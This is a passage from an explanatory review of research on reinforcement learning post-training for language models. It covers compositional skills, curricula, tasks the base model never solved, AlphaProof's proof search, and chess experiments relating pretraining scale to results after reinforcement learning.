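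In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with data structures, such as lists and search trees. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Training on single operations hardly helped with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved both. A small trial with software tools, in which some requests needed one function call and others needed several, gave a similar result.

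The comparison slightly favours sequences, since each one contains several operations and both versions trained for the same number of steps. But the extra practice can't explain the results on segment trees, where the model has to work through separate branches and then merge them. Every version was almost perfect at single operations, yet the version that had practised only single operations fell to nearly zero on larger trees.

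He and colleagues also prove a bound that connects single steps to whole tasks. Let ε be the model's error rate on the single-step problems used in training. For a task of T steps,

failure rate on the whole task ≤ C · ε

where C measures how well the single-step problems represent the situations that come up in a full solution. For each situation, add up its probabilities at all T steps and divide by its probability in the single-step problems. C is the largest of these ratios, and it is always at least T.

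Measured in nines, the guaranteed reliability of the whole task is the reliability of a single step minus log₁₀ C. Even when situations come up equally often in practice and in full solutions, a ten-step task can lose one nine and a hundred-step task can lose two, so guaranteeing 99% reliability over a hundred steps requires 99.99% on each step. If some situation comes up ten times as often in full solutions as in practice, the guarantee drops by another nine.

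The string functions show how much a mismatch can matter. If practice had matched the three-function problems perfectly, 90% accuracy on single functions would have guaranteed at least 70% accuracy on those problems. The model solved almost none of them, because single-function practice never included a nested call.

### Skills without a reachable combination

Two-function problems were useful training material because the model sometimes solved them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, examined what happens when a model has the component skills but no successes to learn from. Qu proposes taking two measurements before reinforcement learning begins. Full-solution support is pass@k on the whole problem, at the largest k that is affordable. Primitive coverage is the model's success rate on its weakest component skill:

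primitive coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, q_m)

where q_j is the chance that the model carries out step j correctly when given the right input and told what to do. It uses the minimum because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. If both measures are high, reinforcement learning only has to make existing solutions more frequent. If only primitive coverage is high, the model has to learn to combine its skills, and if both are low, it probably needs to learn some of the skills first.

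Qu's test used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 27415 gives 74152, and applying G to that gives 04152. Each problem combined two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a solution was rewarded only if every intermediate string was correct.

Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways, then trained each with the same 150 GRPO updates. The table shows pass@1 on 150 held-out problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the later figures averaged over three runs.

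| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
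| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problem in 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the two Qwen models stayed at zero, while Gemma reached 47.6%.

Qu looked for the reason in Gemma's training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, a random sample of 150 problems would contain none that the model had solved about 64% of the time. Gemma's failure to solve any held-out problems was therefore weak evidence that it would never solve one during training. Qu's explanation is post hoc and based on one model, but it fits the earlier finding that learning depends on the number of successes across the whole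 training set.

After training, Gemma's pass@64 was 50.0%, only slightly above its pass@1. On the problems it could solve at all, it succeeded about 95% of the time. The ceiling argument predicts this split between near-certain success and near-certain failure. But the argument also implies that training can't move problems from one side to the other, and here training moved about half of them.

A few examples of mixed sequences made a large difference. In all three models that already knew both operations, 100 examples were enough for reinforcement learning to work. With 300, two of the models finished just below 99% reliability.

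Models that had learned only F did not benefit from 100 mixed examples. With 300, they succeeded on 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 17% and 40%. They still failed almost every test of G on its own, even though they could use it inside a sequence. The primitive coverage measure would therefore have wrongly classed these models as lacking a necessary skill. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

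Even so, the component skills seem to matter a lot. After training on the same 300 mixed examples, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on 75.1% of attempts if it had learned G separately and 0.3% if it hadn't. The extra fine-tuning may explain part of the gap, but the simplest explanation is that knowing the parts makes a combination much easier to teach. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar dependence for models that had to combine remembered facts with new ones in the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught them the combination only after supervised fine-tuning had taught them each skill.

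### Disagreement over how far the skill extends

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) also found that component skills were not enough in their experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with eleven numbers relabelled as arbitrary symbols, which kept the model from relying on ordinary arithmetic. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, with each answer becoming an input to the next problem. The model improved substantially if the fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise it did not improve at all, even though it could solve the separate problems.

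Krishnamurthy and colleagues say their results are in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. The difference may arise partly because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two functions, where their model already had some successes, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with at least three parts. Yuan and colleagues' string problems were also written as nested Python calls, which Llama must have seen many times in pretraining.

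Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report a much tighter limit. Their models wrote programs that transform grids, using 119 basic operations. When the models had been fine-tuned only on one-step programs, GRPO produced no success on two-step problems. Fine-tuning on 250 two-step examples raised pass@64 on those problems to 33.6%, but only if the examples could not be reduced to one step. An example that flips a grid vertically and then horizontally would not qualify, because the two flips equal a half-turn rotation, which a model can learn as one operation.

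Reinforcement learning after that fine-tuning added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more. It also did not improve results on three- or four-step programs, whereas the string model had gone from two functions to five. The programming model had to work out a suitable program from example inputs and outputs, while the string model only had to carry out a sequence it was given. Finding the right combination is probably the harder skill to extend, and in real work the sequence usually isn't given.

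### Choosing the right method

A model also combines skills when it chooses between methods. The symbol arithmetic included evaluation problems, where the model must find the result from a starting value, and inversion problems, where it must find the starting value from the result. Working forwards suits evaluation, and working backwards suits inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on working forwards, working backwards, or a random mixture of both, using problems of two to five steps. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps.

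The forward-only model rose only from 57.0% to 58.3%, and the backward-only model rose from 24.5% to 50.8%. The model that could use both methods rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, or from about 0.3 nines to 1.4. Most of that gain came from learning which method to use on which kind of problem. The model improved on both kinds, so it avoided the trade-off described in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*.

Lucky guesses can inflate coverage here too. The forward-only model solved about 11% of inversion problems both before and after training, little more than the 9.1% expected from guessing among eleven symbols. Guessing 64 times would give a pass@64 of 99.8%, but training would have no method to reinforce in those correct answers.

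### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the training problems should be, using their small models, pretrained this time on word problems of 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model solved nearly all the problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely excludes lucky guesses.

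Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points, both in that range and on harder problems. With training problems of 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations, the reward soon levelled off. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the difficulty of the training problems. Reinforcement learning therefore sharpened the same base model's performance on familiar problems and expanded the range of harder problems it could solve. Each expansion should bring slightly harder problems within range, which is the idea behind curricula that repeatedly move the boundary of what the model can solve.

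Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains why Yue and colleagues found no expansion on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. That may be part of the reason, but the base model failed to solve about 31% of the olympiad problems that Yue and colleagues used, even with 256 attempts at each, which left plenty of room for expansion.

The pretraining mixture also affected how much reinforcement learning helped. Zhang and colleagues kept later training on problems of 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of harder problems in pretraining. More hard problems gave better results before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was largest at a moderate share. When a fifth of the pretraining problems came from the hard end of the range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points.

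In the earlier experiment with two kinds of story, the minimum exposure to the second kind lay between 0.1% and 1% of pretraining. Even at 1%, the model needed to practice on those stories during reinforcement learning. There was little transfer when they made up 1% or less of the reinforcement learning problems, but when they made up 10%, pass@128 on them rose by more than 76 points.

Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, so even 0.1% is roughly 10 million tokens. The threshold also depended on which examples were included. When the 0.1% covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations, instead of only the simplest problems, skills transferred well even if reinforcement learning never included the second kind of story.

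In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed how a small model combined its skills. They pretrained it on single steps of a symbol-rewriting game, in which one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". On the hardest problems, the usual step-by-step solution was too long for the 256-token limit, and the pretrained model solved none of 32 such problems in 1,024 attempts each.

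After reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model reliably solved problems like these within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a". Most of its training problems were short enough to solve step by step, so it had correct solutions to learn from. The pretrained model might have solved more of the hard problems with a longer limit, but the shortcuts were new, since pretraining contained only single steps.

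Rejection fine-tuning found fewer valid shortcuts and many more invalid ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to GRPO's use of failures. Suppose a shortcut appears in k₊ of the n successful rollouts in a group and k₋ of the m failed ones. GRPO changes its probability in proportion to

k₊/n − k₋/m

so a shortcut that is more common among failures becomes less likely, even if a few successful rollouts contain it. Rejection fine-tuning throws away the failures and imitates everything in the successes, including any invalid steps that happened to do no harm. This may also be why it did so badly on the string functions.

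### Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning

If a model lacks either a skill or a reachable combination, mid-training can supply it. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. For N problems with r rollouts each and L tokens per rollout, they estimate that reinforcement learning costs as much as ordinary training on

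(5/3) · N · r · L

tokens, because the model has to generate each rollout as well as learn from it. Both stages used mainly problems of 11 to 14 operations.

For single-attempt accuracy on problems in that range, the best split tested gave 80% of the compute to mid-training and 20% to reinforcement learning. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, the best split was 20% mid-training and 80% reinforcement learning. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems, but with larger budgets, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on them.

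Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using most of the compute for mid-training when the aim is reliability on tasks close to the training data. In that case, a developer could gain reliability without a larger pretraining run, but would still use most of the compute for next-token prediction on worked solutions. The evidence comes from one very small model size and one family of problems, so the best division of compute for a large model could be quite different.

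### The ceiling that survives

The original ceiling counted a task as covered only if the base model sometimes solved it. These experiments support a weaker requirement. The model needs the component skills in a form it can use within a longer solution. It also needs to succeed occasionally on some combination of them, which can be simpler than the one the task requires. What it learns from that combination must then carry over to the task.

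The bound on reliability can keep its form if c is redefined as the share of tasks that meet this requirement. Pretraining or mid-training then has to provide only the parts and a few simple combinations, which is far less work than preparing every solution. How much less depends on how far the model's skill at combining extends beyond those combinations. In the results, it ranges from several extra steps for the string functions to none for the grid programs.

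A model can still be unreliable on tasks below this ceiling. The best string model solved 64% of two-function problems, or 0.44 nines, and it failed longer ones mainly because it made mistakes in single functions that it usually got right. If those mistakes were independent, 99% reliability on four-function problems would require about 99.75% on each function. More pretraining might improve reliability on each function, but further post-training could too, because the model already has successes to learn from.

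## Tasks the starting model never solved

A model that combines familiar skills still needs an occasional success to learn from. Several studies report that reinforcement learning worked even on tasks that the starting model had failed in every one of many attempts. How much of the ceiling argument still holds depends on where the first success came from in each case.

How much "never solved" means depends on the number of attempts. A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Failure across a family of similar problems is much stronger evidence of a low success rate. If a model fails all 128 attempts at each of 100 such problems, its average success rate on the family is probably below 0.023%.

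### An unfamiliar programming language

*RL Grokking Recipe* provides the clearest case. It adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The paper replaces the game's pictures with a small new text language, so the pretraining data could not have contained solutions in it. The language's two main instructions are pullers, which remove the colour at the front of the tape and send the robot down a branch that depends on that colour, and painters, which add a colour to the end. In one family of problems, called HAS, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject the rest.

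Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 HAS test problems in 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it on 742 other HAS problems, with 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. Plain GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, produced no improvement. When the reward was instead the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

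Training succeeded when it started with the partial reward as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing one. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, and then the rate jumped to nearly 100%. The researchers call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress.

The long plateau is less puzzling given the number of programs sampled. At 768 programs per step, even a success rate of 0.01%, which would look like zero on a chart, produces a correct program about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps. The warm-up may only have had to make success rare instead of practically impossible, after which the ordinary reward could raise the success rate further. The signal premise fails during the warm-up, when the model learned from programs that were almost all wrong, but holds after the switch to the ordinary reward.

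The tests supplied some outside information, since they record what a correct program should do with each tape. But they revealed much less than Clay and colleagues' milestones, which followed the steps of a known solution, and nobody showed the model a working HAS program. The result is therefore good evidence that reward-based training can take a model well past what its starting version could do with any practical number of samples.

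This result is weaker evidence about high reliability. Even a perfect score on 100 problems, with four attempts at each, would only show that the failure rate is below about 0.75%, or just over two nines. The researchers saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model and in other problem families, but in one of those families, performance collapsed when training continued after the jump. That is a problem for a developer who wants a third nine, because the extra training would have to come after the jump.

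### Families that stayed out of reach

The same warm-up failed on a harder family, PREPEND. The share of tests passed rose a little and then stopped rising, and no program passed them all. The researchers attributed this to the model's capacity and the difficulty of the problems. Partial credit can also reward programs that are nowhere near a solution. If half the tapes in a test set should be rejected, a program that rejects everything passes half the tests.

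The researchers also tried to reach HAS without partial credit, by training on easier families first. After some basic problems, the model practised REGEX in one run and COMPR in another. REGEX programs recognise repeating patterns of colours, while COMPR programs read the colours as binary digits and compare the number with a threshold. The two families are about equally hard. The model mastered HAS almost completely after practising REGEX, but its success rate stayed low after COMPR. Practice in the new language was not enough, so the model presumably needed practice in matching patterns.

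A separate experiment tested how far such learning generalizes. The model wrote programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons, a task it occasionally solved before training. After training on six basic kinds of scene, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two kinds, such as a box that both rotates and moves. Its success rate was below 10% on the hardest versions of the trained scenes and stayed near zero on scenes whose special starting conditions make the motion perfectly periodic.

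### How a ceiling can move

Training on easier problems first, called a curriculum, helps because the model solves some of them and can learn from those successes. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so almost every group of rollouts would contain no success to learn from. A four-step version of the task succeeds 6.3% of the time, and about 40% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success.

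Suppose practice on four steps raises the success rate per step to 80%. The ten-step version then succeeds 11% of the time, often enough for another round of training. If that round raises the rate per step to 95%, the model completes the full task on more than a third of its attempts.

| Success per step | Four steps | Ten steps | Twenty steps | Groups of eight with a success at twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
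| 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% | 97% |

The model learns only from successes at every stage, just as the signal premise requires. But those successes come from the current model, whereas the ceiling argument fixed the covered fraction c using the base model's success rate, p₀(x). If p_t(x) is the success rate after t steps of training, and c_t is the share of tasks on which it exceeds τ, the bound becomes

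R ≤ c_t + (1 − c_t)τ

and the ceiling moves whenever training changes c_t.

Training on short versions of a task works only if they use the same steps as the long one and the model sometimes gets each step right. If the model never gets the fourteenth of twenty steps right, practice on the other nineteen won't produce a complete solution. A model can also start solving a task occasionally long before it solves it reliably, since 99% success over twenty steps requires about 99.95% success on each.

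### Easier problems of the right kind

Prakash and Buvanesh compared a curriculum with methods meant to work without one, using the star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes, which their starting Qwen model never solved. They tried ordinary reinforcement learning, two ways of crediting individual steps, and an objective that rewards a model for getting at least one of N answers right, which should encourage variety. All four methods left its success rate at zero. Training with the last one also became unstable. Because the model almost always failed, the objective put enormous weight on making wrong answers less likely, and the model began to repeat the same characters. All four methods worked on a much smaller graph, so faulty code probably didn't cause the failures.

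Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on the large graphs when half of the training problems were smaller ones, with five branches of five nodes. Other small graphs didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. In both cases the average reward stalled at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the problems.

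On this task, a developer didn't need to know in advance which easier problems would help. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four sizes of graph in equal parts, and the model learned to solve all of them.

Of the two stronger models in the step-credit experiment, one trained only on five-by-five graphs and solved about 65% of the large ones. The other trained on both sizes and solved about 85%. Most of the improvement on large graphs, including the first success, therefore came from training on other problems, which the no-spillover premise rules out. Even so, 85% is only 0.8 nines, and the method requires an easier version of the task that the model can already solve occasionally.

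### When a teacher supplies the first success

Competition problems can't be ranked by size, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* measures their difficulty by sampling. In each of three rounds, the researchers gave the model up to 256 attempts at every training problem and noted when it first succeeded. They chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve, and had a teacher write worked solutions to them. They trained the model to imitate those solutions, then trained it with GRPO on a range of problems that included enough it could sometimes solve.

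The researchers did this with five models and tested each on 560 problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Across the five models, the total number of problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538, which means they failed on 38 that their starting versions had solved. Averaged over the benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

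The teacher may have supplied the decisive ideas behind these gains, so they don't show that reinforcement learning found the new solutions. The study compares the starting model, plain RLVR and the full curriculum, so it can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the later practice. Imitation can raise coverage by itself. Wu and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same data. Supervised fine-tuning raised pass@256 on olympiad problems from 78.2% to 81.8%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 72.9%. Their dataset had about 103,000 problems, however, while the curriculum needed only about 60 worked solutions per model.

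The starting scores in the curriculum study are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. In tests by Wu and colleagues, which allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, an older DeepSeek model less than a fifth of the size solved 83% with the same number of attempts. A short limit on answer length or a fault in reading the answers could explain the difference. The 8-billion-parameter model accounts for 161 of the 538 unsolved problems, and it may already have been able to solve many of them if allowed to finish its answers.

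### Three thousand steps of ProRL

Very long training on a broad mixture of tasks might provide a curriculum without anyone designing one. ProRL is the best-known attempt at this. Its developers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and trained it further with a modified GRPO. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, but they periodically replaced the copy with a newer one so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point. The model had trained for 3,000 steps by the time the *BroRL* researchers began working with it, compared with 450 in the longest run by Yue and colleagues.

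ProRL's developers reported that the model learned to solve puzzles beyond its starting version's reach. Wu and colleagues, who include several of those developers, retested this with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. They found three patterns on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles:

- On nine tasks, including the graph colouring on which ProRL went from 12% to 96%, both models eventually solved everything.
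- On three tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. These were a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a planning task called boxnet, and colouring graphs with 20 vertices.
- On three others, the starting model overtook ProRL. When counting animals' legs, for example, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

Outside the puzzles, ProRL solved few tasks that the starting model never solved. Its second version gained 48 questions on other benchmarks, only nine of them mathematical. With 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the first version solved 83.3% of the problems, while the starting model solved 93.3%.

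The starting model could solve some of the three puzzles where ProRL stayed ahead, and it solved more of them as it made more attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that it could carry out the individual operations but rarely put together a complete answer, or rarely wrote one in the form that the checker accepted. ProRL had learned the expected format by training on Reasoning Gym, while the starting model often wrote a fraction in different notation or left out the spaces between digits. The researchers rewrote the instructions and the code that reads the answers to allow for this, and ProRL still led on the three puzzles. Without those corrections, the comparison would have counted some changes in formatting as new ability.

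Post-training may have more room to expand what a model can solve on tasks that are rare in pretraining data. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models of 7 and 32 billion parameters both gained coverage on Zebra Puzzles, a synthetic logic task that is probably rarer in pretraining data than mathematics or code. On AIME problems, the smaller model fell behind its base model at large k, as in the Tsinghua experiment, but the larger model stayed ahead throughout. Changes to the sampling settings also affected pass@k at large k, so small differences there deserve some caution.

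Reinforcement learning can also lower the ceiling. Wu and colleagues studied a different run that began from the same model as ProRL. After 30 steps, the trained model solved 13 olympiad problems that the starting model had not, but failed 22 that the starting model had solved. After 300 steps, the gains had shrunk to five and the losses had grown to 61.

### Successes that teach nothing

All these methods aim to produce a first success, assuming that training will then build on it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that models often fail to learn a problem even after solving it during training. They trained three small models on mathematics and tracked the problems that each solved less than 10% of the time at the start. For between 17% and 30% of these problems, the model produced correct rollouts during training but still solved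 them less than 10% of the time at the end, in all three repetitions of the run.

The gap between these problems and the learnable ones remained even when the researchers made sure that one rollout in every eight was correct, replaying earlier correct ones where necessary. It also remained when they used groups of 64 rollouts and when they fine-tuned the model on correct solutions from elsewhere.

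Two observations offer a plausible explanation. The correct answers to these problems often followed incoherent or mistaken reasoning, which is not much use to reinforce. The problems also had unusual gradients, which pulled the network's weights in different directions from those of other problems, so training on other problems did little for them. Extensive mid-training made the gradients of hard problems more like the rest. For this group of problems, the ceiling argument seems right about the lack of transfer between problems, but wrong about whether post-training can raise the success rate on the problems themselves. Next-token prediction on suitable data may be the better remedy.

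### Search against a proof checker

A proof checker verifies every step, so a system that learns from one isn't rewarded for lucky answers. The best-documented such system is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*), which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that a computer can check.

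AlphaProof's developers pretrained its 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. For reinforcement learning they needed far more problems than anyone had written in Lean, so they used a version of Google's Gemini to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it.

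The network suggests possible next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program tries the suggestions, discards those that Lean rejects, and concentrates on the promising branches. Only successful proofs and disproofs go back into training.

Search makes a first success much easier to find. When a step splits a theorem into separate goals, AlphaProof works on each one independently. If two goals each take 100 attempts on average, a model that sampled whole proofs would need about 10,000 attempts to prove both in the same attempt, while AlphaProof would need about 200.

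Reinforcement learning then enabled the search to solve more problems. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that rate even with far more search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof builds a curriculum around a single target problem. Gemini writes variants of the target, such as simplified or more general versions, useful intermediate results and analogous statements. It works from 791 example pairs of a problem and a variant, and a program adds more variants by systematically changing the assumptions or the conclusion. The most promising variants are used to generate others for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of valid statements. A copy of the network then trains on these and on the target until it proves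 the target or runs out of time. The model that first proves the target may therefore have already learned from easier variants of it.

The table shows the share of problems solved on two test sets, one from past IMOs and one from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Compute is measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

| Method and average compute per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
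| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues credit training on variants with solutions that search alone could not reach. The table can't quite establish that, because the last row used 1,000 times as much compute as the longer search. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search gained about 4 percentage points on the IMO problems for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate continued, 500 days of search would solve about 56%, close to the last row's 58.3%. Search may well have diminishing returns before then, but a fair test would give both methods the same compute.

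At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof attempted five problems and proved three, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. People had translated the problems into Lean, and when a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. The two problems AlphaProof failed were both in combinatorics. On past IMO problems, it solved about three-quarters in number theory and algebra but only a fifth in combinatorics, so the curriculum worked much better in some subjects than in others.

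AlphaProof's 58.3% success rate is only about 0.4 nines of reliability. But nearly all its failures are missing answers, because Lean rejects incorrect proofs. A user can therefore trust a proof it finds if the statement was translated correctly. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a checker this strict.

Less detail has been published about later systems. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) discusses several other provers that use reinforcement learning, including Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. By Hubert and colleagues' count, Kimina-Prover solved 1.6% of the Putnam problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3%. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. Its training replays rare successful proofs so that the model has time to learn from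 them, and turns recent failures into proof-repair exercises. A language model grades the proofs, so a convincing but flawed one can earn a reward.

In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of much harder results. The developers have not disclosed how they trained these systems, so the proofs can't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

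## Pretraining scale and data: what they predict about results after reinforcement learning

If pretraining determines how quickly models become reliable, a model with more pretraining should do better after the same reinforcement learning, and by a predictable amount. Most experiments so far can't test this because they started from one or two finished base models. A proper test requires training many base models from scratch and running reinforcement learning on each, which is too expensive for most research groups to do with ordinary language models.

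### Thirty-six runs on chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to keep costs down. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the chess website Lichess. The models write moves instead of words, using four tokens per move from a vocabulary of 81. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

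Shen and colleagues pretrained models of all ten sizes but used only four in the main reinforcement learning runs: 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each of these sizes, they started from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of size and pretraining. Each run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

A pretrained 200-million-parameter model generated the continuations in the fine-tuning examples for models of every size. The two smallest models therefore learned from a larger model's outputs, which may have given them coverage that their pretraining had not. But the examples were the same for every checkpoint, so differences between checkpoints of the same size should still come from pretraining.

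### The joint law

Shen and colleagues fitted all 36 runs with one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles from the third and fourth of five difficulty levels. L is the pretraining loss on games held out from training, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is fixed at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the top of the range studied.

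When a run has used exactly the reference amount, the bracket is zero and f alone gives the success rate. The fitted version is

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 · e^(−12.85 L)

so lowering the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted success rate from 14% to 24%. The other function, g, is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds. If g were 5 points, a value made up for this example, the model predicted to reach 24% would have reached only 19% with a tenth of the compute.

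Pretraining loss correlates very strongly with success after reinforcement learning. When Shen and colleagues ranked the runs by each measure, the correlation between the rankings was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations and −0.99 at 10²⁰, with lower loss going with higher success. The success rates come from a line fitted to each run, which smooths out some noise. The models also differ in size by a factor of 34, and over such a wide range almost any measure of pretraining would produce a high correlation.

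As a harder test, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted f and g, and predicted the missing curve from the model's size and token count. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When they left out every run of one size, the typical error rose to 2.4 points overall and 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model. The formula was therefore least accurate when predicting a larger model's curve from those of smaller models, which is how a developer would want to use it.

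The slope g, the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, depends mainly on pretraining data. Its correlation with the logarithm of the token count is 0.84. In refits that each left out one model size, ten times as many tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 points, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. More pretraining data therefore seems to make reinforcement learning faster as well as giving it a better start, though g is noisier than f.

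The formula also implies a limit on what pretraining alone can do. Shen and colleagues estimate that the loss on human games can't fall below about 0.41, however large the model or its dataset. At that loss, f gives a success rate of about 68% (0.5 nines) at the reference compute. This figure is rough because it extrapolates well beyond the runs they trained, but it shows that a lower loss can keep predicting better results without leading to high reliability.

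### Dividing the budget

The same runs show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small compute budgets to 32% at large ones. The fitted formula gives a similar trend across model sizes, with the best share rising from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model is best to 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model is best. Splits close to the best one give almost the same success rate.

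Pretraining still takes most of the compute, but it has diminishing returns. A developer who put all extra compute into pretraining would improve pass@1 more slowly than one who also expanded reinforcement learning.

Pass@16 rose quickly at the start of reinforcement learning for the 20-million-parameter model, then more slowly. It stayed nearly flat for the larger models and fell slightly in some runs. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning with the same compute did.

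After fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, pretraining loss also predicted pass@16 better than pass@1. A curve based on loss alone explained 89% of the variation in pass@16 and 77% of the variation in pass@1. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies coverage, at least on these games, although loss and coverage can diverge when a model learns to favour one common kind of answer. Sixteen is also a small number of attempts compared with the hundreds that Yue and colleagues used.

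### Moves that started below 5%

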